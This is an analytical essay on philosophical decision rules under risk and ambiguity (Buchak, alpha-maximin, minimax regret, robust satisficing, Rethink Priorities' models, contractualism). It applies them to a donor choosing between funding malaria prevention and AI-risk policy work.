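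In her example, the terrible event has a utility of −100, an ordinary future 0 and the wonderful event 100. The insurance lowers the probability of the terrible event by 0.01, and the lottery ticket raises the probability of the wonderful one by 0.01, so each adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit of expected utility. The steady program adds slightly more than 1 unit if the future is ordinary and nothing otherwise, so its expected benefit is also 1 unit. Someone who maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent among the three.

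To see what the two kinds of aversion do, suppose that the terrible and wonderful events each start with a 5 percent probability. The third column of the table uses the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*². In the last column, the donor knows only that the insurance and the ticket each shift the probability by between 0 and 0.02. She gives a weight of one quarter to the highest expected utility in that range and three quarters to the lowest.

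| Program | Gain in expected utility | Gain for a risk-averse donor | Gain for an ambiguity-averse donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady program | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.91 | 0.5 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 1 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

The risk-averse donor ranks the insurance first because all of its benefit comes in the cases where things would otherwise go worst. The ambiguity-averse donor ranks the steady program first. She doesn't know how much the insurance or the ticket would achieve, so she marks both down equally, regardless of the cases in which they help.

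Buchak points out that if the three programs are equally good on average, no attitude to risk can by itself put the steady program ahead of both alternatives, because people who avoid risk prefer the insurance and people who seek it prefer the ticket. Only ambiguity aversion can put the steady program first. This assumes that the terrible event is much worse than an ordinary future, which already includes people who live in poverty and die young.

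Many people are averse to both risk and ambiguity, and they need to know which attitude is stronger. With the same risk function, the insurance is worth 3.84 if it shifts the probability by 0.02 and nothing if it has no effect. A donor who gives the better case a quarter of the weight values the insurance at 0.96 and narrowly prefers the steady program. At 30 percent, she values the insurance at 1.15 and prefers it.

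If extinction is the worst outcome, Option B is insurance against it. In Pettigrew's model, B is closer to a lottery ticket, because most of its value comes from making a rare and very happy future more likely. A donor who accepts that model and dislikes both risk and ambiguity has two reasons to choose A.

### Why the two attitudes are easy to confuse

Ambiguity-averse and risk-averse people may both say that they are preparing for the worst case. An ambiguity-averse person means the least favorable probabilities that the evidence allows, while a risk-averse person means the least favorable outcomes. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak shows that either attitude can support both the difference principle and the precautionary principle. She also shows that a more moderate version of either attitude gives the worst case extra weight, but not all the weight.

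Ambiguity aversion and risk aversion have different effects when a probability is known exactly. If scientists established that a disaster had a probability of exactly 3 percent, ambiguity aversion would give a person no reason to weight it more heavily than that. A risk-averse person with the function *p*² would still give it a weight of 5.9 percent.

In climate policy, ambiguity aversion and giving extra weight to bad outcomes both usually favor cutting emissions, because much of the ambiguity is about how bad the damage will be. In the choice between A and B, the ambiguity is about how well the remedy works. The pessimistic assumption is that B achieves nothing, so ambiguity aversion counts against B.

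Buchak thinks risk aversion is the better foundation for worst-case principles, because it picks out the ethical facts that should matter to people who hold those principles. One advantage is that a threat then keeps its priority when researchers learn how likely it is. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak applies the idea to climate policy. Her approach often leads to the same policies as a precautionary principle, but it also accounts for what precautions cost.

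### Alpha-maximin and its critics

The last column of the table uses a rule called alpha-maximin. It values an option at

α × (highest expected utility in the range) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected utility in the range).

A donor with α = 0 considers only the lowest figure, and one with α = 1 considers only the highest. A donor with α below 0.5 counts as ambiguity-averse.

Option A saves 2,000 lives whatever α is. B saves between 0 and 8,000 expected lives, so its value is 8,000α, and a donor prefers A whenever α is below 0.25. That requires a fairly strong aversion to ambiguity. A donor with α = 0.4 is averse to ambiguity but still values B at 3,200 lives. Counting the 80 billion future people raises the top of B's range to 88,000, and she then prefers A only if α is below about 0.023. If B could also cause as many deaths as it could prevent, its value would be 8,000 × (2α − 1), and she would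 prefer A whenever α was below 0.625.

Alpha-maximin uses only the two ends of the range. Suppose two AI projects could each save between 0 and 8,000 expected lives, but most of the plausible estimates are near 7,000 for the first and near 500 for the second. Alpha-maximin ranks them equally, and would rank the second higher if its top estimate were slightly larger. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object to alpha-maximin for this reason, using an example about tax policies.

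Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that ambiguity aversion itself leads people into bad bargains. Suppose someone would rather bet on a fair coin than on a new drug with an unknown chance of passing its trial. She prefers a bet on heads to a bet that the drug passes, and a bet on tails to a bet that it fails. Before the results come out, a friend will tell her whether the coin and the trial "match", meaning heads and a pass or tails and a failure.

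- If they match, a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet on a pass does, so she no longer has a reason to prefer heads. Nor does she have a reason to prefer tails to a failure.
- If they don't match, a bet on a pass wins exactly when a bet on tails does, and a bet on a failure wins exactly when a bet on heads does. If she now likes tails at least as much as heads, she must like a pass at least as much as heads, and her first preference has gone. If she likes heads more, she must like a failure more than tails, and her second preference has reversed.

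So she will lose one of her two original preferences whatever the friend says, and she can work this out beforehand. Elga and Gustafsson argue that a trader could exploit such a person by getting her to give up, for nothing, something she could have kept.

A donor who makes a single gift will probably never meet such a trader, but the argument still suggests that ambiguity is no reason to treat B differently from a project with known odds. If she accepts that, she needs one probability for each possible effect of B. If her average falls at the midpoint of the range, she would choose B.

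### Minimax regret

Another rule compares each option with the best choice the donor could have made in hindsight. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book he first published in 1954, developed it from the work of Abraham Wald. The regret of an act is the difference between what it achieves and what the best available act would have achieved in the same state. If *m*(*s*) is the value of the best act in state *s*, the rule picks the act that achieves

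minₐ maxₛ [*m*(*s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*)].

Savage called this difference "loss" because he found "regret" too emotional and because people may never learn what they missed. Economists and philosophers mostly call the rule minimax regret.

The table applies it to the donor's choice. Each cell gives the expected number of lives saved, with the regret in brackets.

| | B has no effect | B has its full effect | Largest regret |
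|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2,000 (0) | 2,000 (6,000) | 6,000 |
| Option B | 0 (2,000) | 8,000 (0) | 2,000 |
| A quarter to A, three quarters to B | 500 (1,500) | 6,500 (1,500) | 1,500 |

If the donor has to choose one option, she chooses B. If she can divide the money and each dollar does as much good as the last, she does best by giving $2.5 million to A and $7.5 million to B. Moving more money to either option would increase her regret in one of the two cases.

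Savage thought that calling minimax regret too pessimistic confused it with maximin. He discussed an example from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann in which someone watches a series of tosses of a possibly biased coin and then states a probability, *q*, that the next toss will be heads. She pays a fine of (1 − *q*)² if it is heads and *q*² if it is tails. Under maximin, she should say one half even after seeing 100 heads in a row, because this guarantees a fine of one quarter, and no other answer has a lower expected fine if the coin is fair. Minimax regret subtracts the fine she would expect even if she knew the coin's bias, since that part is not a mistake. Under this rule, she should use what she has seen. After 100 tosses, her largest regret is then about 0.002, compared with 0.25 if she always says one half.

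The same correction changes the result for extinction. Outcome maximin favored A because humanity might die out whatever the donor did, and A's children would at least have ten more years. In that state, a donor who chose B regrets only 20,000 years of life, and she never regrets more than 120,000 in any state. A donor who chose A would regret almost 320 billion years if B would have prevented the extinction. Minimax regret applied to outcomes therefore favors B, but it would do so even if B had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction. Applying it to expected lives, as in the table, avoids this problem.

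### How an extra option can reverse the choice

Now suppose the donor learns of option D, a research program for a new malaria drug that would cost the whole $10 million. If AI progress stalls, B achieves nothing and D saves 9,000 lives. If AI advances quickly, B has its full effect and D saves nobody, because AI finds the drug anyway.

| | B has no effect | B has its full effect | Largest regret |
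|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2,000 (7,000) | 2,000 (6,000) | 7,000 |
| Option B | 0 (9,000) | 8,000 (0) | 9,000 |
| Option D | 9,000 (0) | 0 (8,000) | 8,000 |

The donor now chooses A. B has gone from first place to last, although she doesn't fund D and has learned nothing new about what A and B achieve. Splitting the money between A and B no longer helps, because every dollar she moves to B increases her regret if B has no effect.

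Savage credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and illustrates it with a customer who plans to buy one kind of meat but asks for duck when he hears that the butcher also has goose. Similarly, a fundraiser could sway a donor who follows minimax regret by describing a project that nobody will fund. The donor also has to decide which of the world's thousands of charities to compare, since each addition might change her choice. Alpha-maximin doesn't have this problem, because it values each option separately.

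Savage accepted that no rule that behaves like this can identify the best act, but he knew of nobody who had claimed it could. He thought minimax regret was at most a rule of thumb for people who cannot settle on probabilities. He also found the behavior less strange in a group, since a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose was also available. By the 1972 edition he no longer trusted minimax regret even as a rule of thumb, and he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

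In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) gives a stronger defense. He argues that people facing ambiguity should look for a robust choice, and since robustness depends on the alternatives, they can legitimately violate the usual rules of consistency. This is plausible for someone who wants to avoid any large mistake, because D changes how large a mistake B could be. It is much less plausible for a donor who wants to know whether A or B does more good.

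### Splitting a gift between causes

Minimax regret is the only rule so far that recommends splitting the gift. Under expected utility, if the first dollar does more good in one charity than in the other, so does the last, unless returns diminish, so the whole gift should go to that charity. Alpha-maximin also recommends giving everything to one charity here, because the value of a split between A and B always lies between 2,000 and 8,000α and so can't be higher than both. A donor who couldn't divide the money could draw lots, with a three-in-four chance of funding B, and would have the same expected regret as with the split. Savage noted that someone who maximizes expected utility never needs to draw lots, because the expected utility of doing so is an average of the options' expected utilities and can't exceed the highest of them.

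Risk aversion can justify splitting a donation between charities. In another of Buchak's examples, a donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good, with an even chance of each at either charity. If exactly one charity does 2 units per $100, splitting the money yields 3 units for certain, while giving everything to one yields 2 or 4. With the risk function *p*², the split is worth 3 and the single gift 2.5. If the two charities succeed or fail independently, the split is worth only 2.625, and if they always succeed or fail together, its advantage disappears. Research on Alzheimer's disease may be like the first case if two teams rely on opposite theories of its cause.

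Splitting can also reduce ambiguity, but only if the unknown probabilities constrain each other. Suppose the donor knows that one charity has a 25 percent chance of being the more effective kind and the other has a 75 percent chance, but not which is which. Giving everything to one charity has an expected value of either 2.5 or 3.5, while an even split has an expected value of 3. The choice between A and B is different because A's effect is not ambiguous and does not limit how badly B might do.

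These arguments assume that the rest of the world is free of risk, and Buchak describes how the conclusion can change when it isn't. If one charity protects against a danger that already exists, a risk-averse donor may want to give it everything, as she might with B. If she knows that other people will give far more to one of the two charities, she can balance the total by giving everything to the other. Snowden thinks that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to large grant-makers rather than to typical individual donors. A donor giving $10 million may fall between the two.

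### Making a difference and improving the world

A donor who balances other people's gifts cares about the total good that everyone achieves. The calculations that led ambiguity-averse donors to A counted only the good that the donor's own money achieves. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that caring about the total good and caring about one's own contribution are different aims, and that only the first is true benevolence.

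In one of their examples, Jon hears of a landslide and can join the rescue. If the landslide is mild, he will save two people and one will die. If it is severe, he will save six and 14 will die. If he wants to make the largest difference, he will hope for the severe landslide.

Jon can't choose the landslide, so his preference does no harm. Under uncertainty, however, such preferences can affect what people do. Suppose a coin will be flipped, and if a donor does nothing, the world will contain 10 units of good on heads and none on tails. She can either add 10 units whichever way the coin lands, or add 21 units only if it lands tails.

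| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if she does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World if she adds 10 either way | 20 | 10 |
| World if she adds 21 on tails | 10 | 21 |

The second gift is better for the world, because it gives even chances of 10 and 21 rather than 10 and 20. But it also carries a 50 percent chance that the donor will have achieved nothing, so she may choose the first gift if she dislikes risk in her own contribution.

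This kind of risk aversion explains why people call malaria nets the safe choice, although in Buchak's model, caution about the world as a whole favors the insurance.

Aversion to ambiguity in one's own contribution doesn't lead a single donor to choose an option that is plainly worse for the world, as in the coin example. But Greaves and colleagues show that it can make a group do worse for certain. Two donors each bet on one of two urns. The first urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and nobody knows the mixture in the second. One donor wins if the ball drawn from her chosen urn is black, and the other wins if it is red. Each winning bet saves 10 lives with the first urn and 10.5 with the second. If the unknown chance of winning with the second urn lies between 40 and 60 percent, a donor whose α is below about 0.38 will choose the first. If both donors do so, exactly one wins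 and they save 10 lives. If both chose the second urn instead, exactly one would still win, but they would save 10.5.

The example works because the two bets offset each other. A thousand gifts to B would not offset each other, because they would all fail if AI-risk work had no effect. The group argument is therefore weaker against a donor who chooses A over B.

The distinction between the two aims still matters, because the risk of extinction is ambiguous before anyone donates. Suppose the risk is between 0 and 10 percent, and B removes one part in 100,000 of it. B then saves nobody if there is no risk and 8,000 expected lives if the risk is 10 percent, the same range as before. A donor who is pessimistic about her own contribution assumes there is no risk, which makes B useless, and chooses A. A donor who is pessimistic about the world assumes the risk is 10 percent, which makes B most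 useful, and chooses B. When alpha-maximin is applied to the total number of lives, B is worth 8,000 × (1 − α), and A wins only if α is above 0.75. This result depends on B achieving most when the risk is highest. If B's effect did not depend on the size of the risk, pessimism about the world would also count against B.

Donors may reply that they want their lives to be meaningful, and that saving children does more for this than a donation that probably changes nothing. Greaves and colleagues accept that this explains the donors' preference. But they doubt that it justifies the preference for someone who finds meaning in benevolence, because she would then be seeking meaning in something that conflicts with benevolence. *Better difference-making views*, an online post, makes a similar complaint about people who refuse to cause harm even when doing so would lead to better results, saying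 that they seem too concerned with their own position. Greaves and colleagues don't go that far, because they allow that someone may have strong moral reasons not to kill one person to save others. But donors who want to make a difference usually think that they are simply trying to do good.

### Robust satisficing

Policy analysts who work on long-term problems have developed another approach for cases of "deep uncertainty", in which the evidence is too poor to say which of several possible futures is more likely. Around 2000, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed Robust Decision Making. Analysts using this method simulate how each policy would perform in many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies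 for clean technology, and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination was preferable if serious climate damage and certain departures from standard economic assumptions were both at least moderately likely.

Mogensen and Thorstad examine the principle behind such advice, which they call robust satisficing. One version tells people to choose the option whose expected value is good enough under the largest share of the probabilities that the evidence allows. Suppose the donor gives equal weight to every point in B's range from 0 to 8,000 lives. If her threshold for good enough is 1,000 lives, A meets it across the whole range and B meets it in seven eighths of the range, so she chooses A. If her threshold is 3,000, A never meets it and B meets it in five eighths of the range, so she chooses B. In general, she chooses A at any threshold up to 2,000 and B at any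 threshold between 2,000 and 8,000.

An older rule, Starr's domain criterion, picks the option that is best, rather than good enough, under the largest share of the probabilities. It favors B, which beats A in three quarters of the range. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two rules to voting systems in which each possible probability has a vote. Under the domain criterion, similar options can split the vote. If 40 percent of voters want a carbon tax and 60 percent want a tax combined with subsidies, the combination wins. But if the combination comes in two versions that get 30 percent each, the tax wins. When voters can approve of more than one option, those who want a combination can support both versions.

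A fixed threshold also prevents the reversal that option D caused, because whether A or B is good enough doesn't depend on what else is available. Analysts at RAND often define "good enough" as having little regret, which makes it depend on the other options again. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against this definition.

They also worry that the approach relies on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. Measuring the share of the range in which an option passes looks much like treating every point in the range as equally likely. A donor willing to do that could calculate B's expected value, 4,000 lives, and choose B. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the right response to poor evidence may be an imprecise opinion, so the probabilities in the range need not be rival guesses at one true figure. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is, and it doesn't suit a donor who thinks that B has a definite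 but unknown effect.

They also found no guidance from the analysts on how much regret is small enough, so decision-makers presumably have to set the threshold themselves. A donor might require her gift to save at least as many lives as it would at an established health charity. At GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life for mosquito nets, $10 million would have to save at least 1,818 people, and she would choose A. At its figure of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, the threshold is 2,857 and she would choose B, though she would then have good reason to consider funding the supplements instead.

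## Cost-effectiveness models that give extra weight to bad outcomes

The range given so far for Option B's effect has been an assumption. Researchers who advise donors have tried to estimate such effects instead and then apply rules for cautious choice to the estimates. An early attempt is Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), written for Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit that studies how donors can do the most good.

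### The projects and the kinds of caution

Duffy compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, with a campaign for road-safety laws in developing countries that had about a 24 percent chance of success. She also included campaigns to free hens from cages, two projects for farmed shrimp, and two hypothetical existential-risk projects. The "risky" existential-risk project has a larger expected effect than the "conservative" one, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to raise the risk by mistake. Duffy modelled both with benefits lasting 100 to 1,000 years, then with benefits lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years. She measured everything in years of healthy human life, converting animal suffering with estimates of how likely each species is to be sentient and how much it can suffer. She says many of the inputs are guesses.

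She then applied three kinds of caution.

- Aversion to bad states of the world. Duffy used Buchak's rule on eight possible states, which combine whether hens are suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. A project gets extra credit for making the worst of these states less likely or less bad.
- Aversion to making no difference, or to doing harm. The rule is the same, but it ranks the changes that the donor's own money could cause. An existential-risk project counts as doing good only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. (A second version weights harms by their size instead of their rank and gives similar results.)
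- Aversion to ambiguity. Here a project gets credit for any fall in the probability of catastrophe. Because the estimates of that fall vary widely, Duffy gave the lowest ones disproportionate weight. She also added this step to the first kind of caution.

The table gives some of her scores per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units but less than 10,000, and each further point means ten times as much. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing, and 0 means a value between −10 and 10. The scores are best compared within a column.

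| Project | Expected value | Averse to bad states | Averse to bad states and strongly averse to ambiguity | Averse to making no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, 10,000 to 100,000 years | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Conservative project, 10,000 to 100,000 years | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Risky project, 100 to 1,000 years | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Conservative project, 100 to 1,000 years | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
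| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mosquito nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Road-safety laws | 1 | Not given | Not given | 0 |

If the benefits of the existential-risk projects last tens of thousands of years, they do at least five times as much good as anything else on the list, both in expected value and under aversion to bad states. The last column reverses this ranking. Nets score 1 everywhere because they almost certainly help. Road-safety laws have about the same expected value as nets, but even low to moderate aversion to making no difference cuts their relative value by at least half. This aversion therefore also matters when a donor chooses between two ways of helping the poor.

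Cage-free campaigns beat nets by more than a factor of ten under almost every rule. That result assumes that a hen, if sentient, has on average 29 percent of a human's capacity for welfare. If the assumed range is instead 1 to 4 percent, the campaigns still beat nets, but by less than a factor of ten.

### How slight caution can reverse the result

Duffy describes how cautious a donor is by the probability of success they would require to choose a gamble that might save 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain. Someone who maximizes expected utility would gamble at any probability above 1 percent. A donor who is averse to making no difference and requires at least 3 percent would fund none of the four existential-risk projects. The last column of the table uses a threshold of 5 percent.

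Thresholds of 3 and 5 percent are not extreme. If the risk function is a power of *p*, they correspond to exponents of about 1.3 and 1.5, and Pettigrew used 1.5. The function *p*² in Buchak's examples would raise the threshold to 10 percent.

Option B shows why a little caution has such a large effect. At the midpoint of its range, B is worth 4,000 expected lives and can't do any harm, but the donor with the 3 percent threshold values it at only 42 lives and prefers option A's 2,000. Suppose instead that B has a 1 in a million chance of preventing extinction and a 1 in 2 million chance of causing it. Its expected value is still 4,000 lives, but the rule raises the weight of the harm by about 30 percent and divides the weight of the benefit by about 75, so B counts as a loss of around 5,100 lives. B becomes worse than doing nothing once its chance of causing extinction is about a hundredth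 of its chance of preventing it.

It is hard to believe that any AI policy work has so small a chance of doing harm, so a donor with this attitude should reject nearly all of it, along with most other attempts to influence rare and enormous events. That seems a good reason to doubt the attitude, in addition to the objection by Greaves and colleagues that it isn't true benevolence.

### Duration, backfiring and the spread of estimates

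Assuming that the benefits last 100 times as long raises the expected value of both existential-risk projects about 100 times. Their large lead over nets therefore depends mostly on how long the benefits are assumed to last. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series that includes Duffy's report, cites a companion study by Arvo Muñoz Morán suggesting that reductions in risk are unlikely to last more than 50 years. One reason is that somebody else might have done the same work soon afterwards. If the 50-year estimate is right, even Duffy's shorter period is too long.

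In a 2023 follow-up, also published by Rethink Priorities, Duffy counted only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. Nets then provide about 19 years of healthy life per $1,000. An existential-risk project does ten times as well if a billion dollars lowers the risk by about 0.015 percentage points. At its midpoint, Option B would lower the risk by a third of that for the same money, assuming 100 gifts of $10 million have 100 times the effect of one. On Duffy's figures, this makes B roughly three times as good as nets, not far from the twofold advantage it had when only people now alive counted.

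The follow-up has 12 existential-risk scenarios, two of which isolate the danger of backfiring. In both, there is a 90 percent chance of affecting the risk. In the safer one, any effect has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. In the other, that chance is 45 percent, but success reduces the risk by twice as much, so the expected values are almost the same. The table converts Duffy's scores into approximate units per $1,000.

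| Rule | Safer project | Project likelier to backfire | Mosquito nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 188 | 200 | 19 |
| Averse to making no difference (3 percent threshold) | 2 | −60 | 20 |
| Strongly averse to ambiguity about the fall in risk | 125 | 40 | 16 |
| Averse to bad states | 25 | 25 | 20 |

The danger of backfiring matters most to a donor who wants to have personally prevented a catastrophe. Duffy grants that this standard may be too strict and that a donor could reasonably value lowering the probability of catastrophe in itself. On that view, both projects do better than bed nets, even for a donor who is strongly averse to ambiguity.

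The last row is surprising because, in Duffy's table, aversion to bad states shrinks the advantage of existential-risk work over nets from about tenfold to about 25%. Yet Duffy writes that this aversion makes existential-risk work more attractive relative to other causes, as it did in Buchak's comparison of insurance with steady programs. The existential-risk projects in the first report also lose ground to nets under this rule. Anyone citing the model in support of putting the worst outcome first would need to address this discrepancy.

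The spread of the estimates matters as well as their average. In the first report, the risky project with long-lasting benefits scores 3 under mild aversion to ambiguity about the fall in risk and −5 under strong aversion, while the conservative project scores 4 in both cases. Ambiguity aversion is therefore compatible with existential-risk work, but it favors projects that are very likely to reduce the risk, if a donor can find them.

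Some of the follow-up's assumptions favor existential-risk work, namely that every project lowers the risk on average, that a mistake raises the risk by less than a success would lower it, and that $100 million is fairly likely to have some effect. Duffy's assumption that donations to global health have only small downsides favors global health. In November 2023 she reran the follow-up with a revised estimate of the burden of malaria, which made no appreciable difference.

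### Objections to the 2023 work

*Rethink's CURVE Sequence* defends expected value, objecting that risk aversion leads to clearly bad decisions and does not even prevent fanaticism, which is letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit decide everything. The second objection holds for the donor with the 3 percent threshold. She values a harmless version of B at 42 lives when 8 billion people are at stake, but she would choose it over A if more than about 380 billion were. Aversion to making no difference raises the stakes needed for a tiny probability to decide the choice, but does not stop it from doing so.

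The review's other main complaint is that the series treats existential-risk work as a single category. Some projects, such as shaping the values built into the first very powerful AI, might have effects that nobody could later undo, so the worry about duration would not apply to them. Muñoz Morán thanked the reviewer for the suggestions and did not dispute them. This suggestion is reasonable, but a mistake in such a project could also be irreversible, and a cautious donor would weigh that possibility more heavily than the success.

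The author still favors existential-risk work, and gives an argument that doesn't require certainty that maximizing expected value is the right rule. A donor who is unsure which rule is right can average the values that the rules assign to each option, weighting each rule by its plausibility. Since expected value puts such a high value on preventing extinction, that rule should dominate the average. Newer figures from Rethink Priorities make it possible to check whether it does.

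### The 2026 figures for global health and AI risk

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. It uses a successor to these models that replaces the imaginary projects with real grantmaking funds and allows for diminishing returns, which Duffy's first model left out. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* describes an example with a $10 million budget and data from March 2026. The donor in the example gives no weight to animals and counts benefits more than 500 years away at a tenth of their value.

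Each unit in the scores below is worth one year of human life. The second column gives every simulated result full weight. The third gives less weight to results above the 97.5th percentile. The weight falls rapidly, to 1 percent of normal at the 99th percentile and to zero for the very highest results.

| Fund | All results count fully | The best 2.5 percent count for little |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's grants fund | 20,024 | 19,796 |
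| AI-risk fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| Biosecurity fund | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |

In the second column, the whole $10 million goes to biosecurity, and the AI fund beats GiveWell by a factor of more than 10²⁵. In the third column, the whole sum goes to GiveWell, whose score falls by about 1 percent because its results vary little.

The AI fund's loss in the third column is about 25 times as large as its gain in the second. Its positive expected value must therefore be the small difference between enormous benefits in the best few percent of simulations and enormous harms in the others. A slight change to either could make giving to the fund worse than doing nothing, even for a donor who maximizes expected utility.

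This also weakens the argument about averaging. With 80 percent confidence in the skeptical column and 20 percent in the other, the biosecurity fund still has a huge positive average, as *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* predicts. The AI fund's average is hugely negative, because the skeptical column assigns enormous negative values to AI work. A donor would need more than 96 percent confidence in counting every result fully for the AI fund to beat GiveWell, but only about 5 percent for the biosecurity fund to do so.

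Rethink Priorities describes another way to combine the two views, in which the donor divides the budget between them and spends each share as that view recommends. GiveWell would then receive $8 million and the biosecurity fund $2 million. This prevents large estimates from determining the whole allocation, though a donor who believes the estimates may wonder why she should ignore their size.

### Revisions and remaining disputes

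The numbers with 30 zeros come from counting many future generations. A reader of the launch announcement asked whether the model therefore depends on giving any weight to years more than 500 from now. Duffy agreed that it can be sensitive to this, but said the fund draws on 14 worldviews, five of which ignore everything more than 100 years away. She also said the model largely assumes that the present danger is temporary and that the risk falls if humanity gets through it. In the 2023 series, David Rhys Bernard had listed 18 premises that this assumption may need, all disputed to some degree.

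Another reader doubted that 46 percent of the money should go to ordinary animal welfare work when AI might transform the world. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the model already cuts the value of all work outside AI risk by 40 percent, a figure he chose after informally asking several people. Raising the cut to 90 percent would not move much more money to AI. One possible reason is that a 40 percent cut to GiveWell's value in the table leaves it with about 12,000 units, still far below the AI fund in one column and far above it in the other.

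A third commenter argued that the researchers' backgrounds leaned toward animal welfare and catastrophic risk, and that a model with so many subjective inputs needs a more balanced team. Davis answered that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and that critics can inspect the published inputs and point to specific mistakes.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the current version, which separates two things that the March example combined. A "skeptical profile" lowers extreme estimates that a donor distrusts, while a "risk profile" penalizes projects that might do nothing or cause harm. This is an improvement, because a person can think an estimate is too optimistic without being averse to risk. Each worldview can also discount effects that may fade over time or whose direction is unpredictable. Each fund now has its own multiplier for AI, which replaces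 the uniform cut and can be above 1 if AI is likely to make the fund's work more effective.

The 97.5 percent threshold is a judgment call, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges, and a different threshold would have given different results. Rethink Priorities says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it will publish a detailed analysis of how sensitive the allocation is to such choices, but it has not yet done so. For the AI fund, that analysis matters more than more precise estimates, because the sign of the fund's score depends on the top few percent of simulations.

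## Comparing the strongest claims of individuals

The models in the previous section add up benefits across people, so a tiny chance of helping enormous numbers can outweigh a large benefit to a few. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects that kind of addition. His *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) defends contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it.

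Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, retells Scanlon's best-known example, Transmitter Room. Jones, a technician, is getting very painful shocks from exposed wires he touched in the room that broadcasts the World Cup final. The only way to free him is to switch off a machine, which would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks a bystander must free Jones, no matter how many millions of people are watching.

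This verdict follows from two restrictions. People can object to a principle only because of how it affects them, and they cannot add their objections together to make a stronger one. Each viewer can complain about missing ten minutes of football, but no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's.

A strict version of this rule has a simple form. If *w*ᵢ(*a*) is how well person *i* can expect to do under act *a*, and *m*ᵢ is how well she would do under the option that is best for her, the rule picks the act that achieves

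minₐ maxᵢ [*m*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ(*a*)].

Comparing the strongest claims of individuals is minimax regret applied to people instead of states. As with maximin, one person's situation determines the choice, regardless of how many people are on each side. But the deciding factor in contractualism is how much a person stands to lose, rather than how badly off she is, as in maximin. Contractualism therefore avoids the problem that the labor-camp prisoners posed for the difference principle. The prisoners each gain a few minutes of expected life from option B, the AI-risk work, so their claims are weaker than those of the children, who each gain 44 days from option A, the malaria program.

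### Three steps from electric shocks to malaria nets

Rethink Priorities first argues that preventing a few grave harms takes priority over preventing any number of tiny ones, when all the harms are certain. Transmitter Room supports an even stronger claim, that we should free Jones even though doing so causes the viewers' loss, which is harder to justify than failing to prevent it.

The second step extends this to probabilities using ex ante contractualism, in which the strength of a person's claim depends on how much an act would improve their own prospects. Suppose Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1 percent chance each. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 saves two lives on average and helping Amy saves half a life, but Amy's claim is 50 times as strong as any other, so on this view the rescuer should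 probably help her.

Malaria nets reduce some people's risk of death far more than existential-risk work reduces anyone's. A donor cannot tell which children would otherwise die, but every child who might receive a net becomes somewhat safer. Work on extinction risk protects everyone alive, but makes each person only very slightly safer.

The stipulated figures for A and B fit this pattern. A lowers each child's risk of death by 2 in 1,000. B lowers each person's by at most 1 in a million, which is 2,000 times less. With that maximum reduction, B saves four times as many expected lives as A, yet nobody's claim to B is nearly as strong as a child's claim to A. B would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points to give anyone an equal claim, and even then only people with as many years to lose as the children would have one.

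Rethink Priorities concedes that its verdict would reverse if the risk from AI were high enough, a donor could reduce it by enough, and the catastrophe would come soon enough to threaten people now alive. Fischer and his co-author doubt that most people's views about AI meet these conditions. They mention a common assumption that efforts to prevent extinction might lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, which is a twentieth of the reduction that A gives each child.

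A high estimate of the danger is not enough by itself to make B match A. If the risk is 3 percent, B would have to remove a fifteenth of it. If the risk is 25 percent, B would still have to remove 1/125 of it, and few people would expect $10 million to do that.

### People who might never exist

Some contractualists think that people who do not exist yet have no claims. Rethink Priorities allows that they do, but finds the claims extremely weak. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his life and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so a single couple could have any of around 700 quadrillion genetically different children. Each of these possible people has almost no chance of existing, and the chance that a donation makes the difference is also small. The 80 billion future people in the running example therefore add practically nothing to the case for B.

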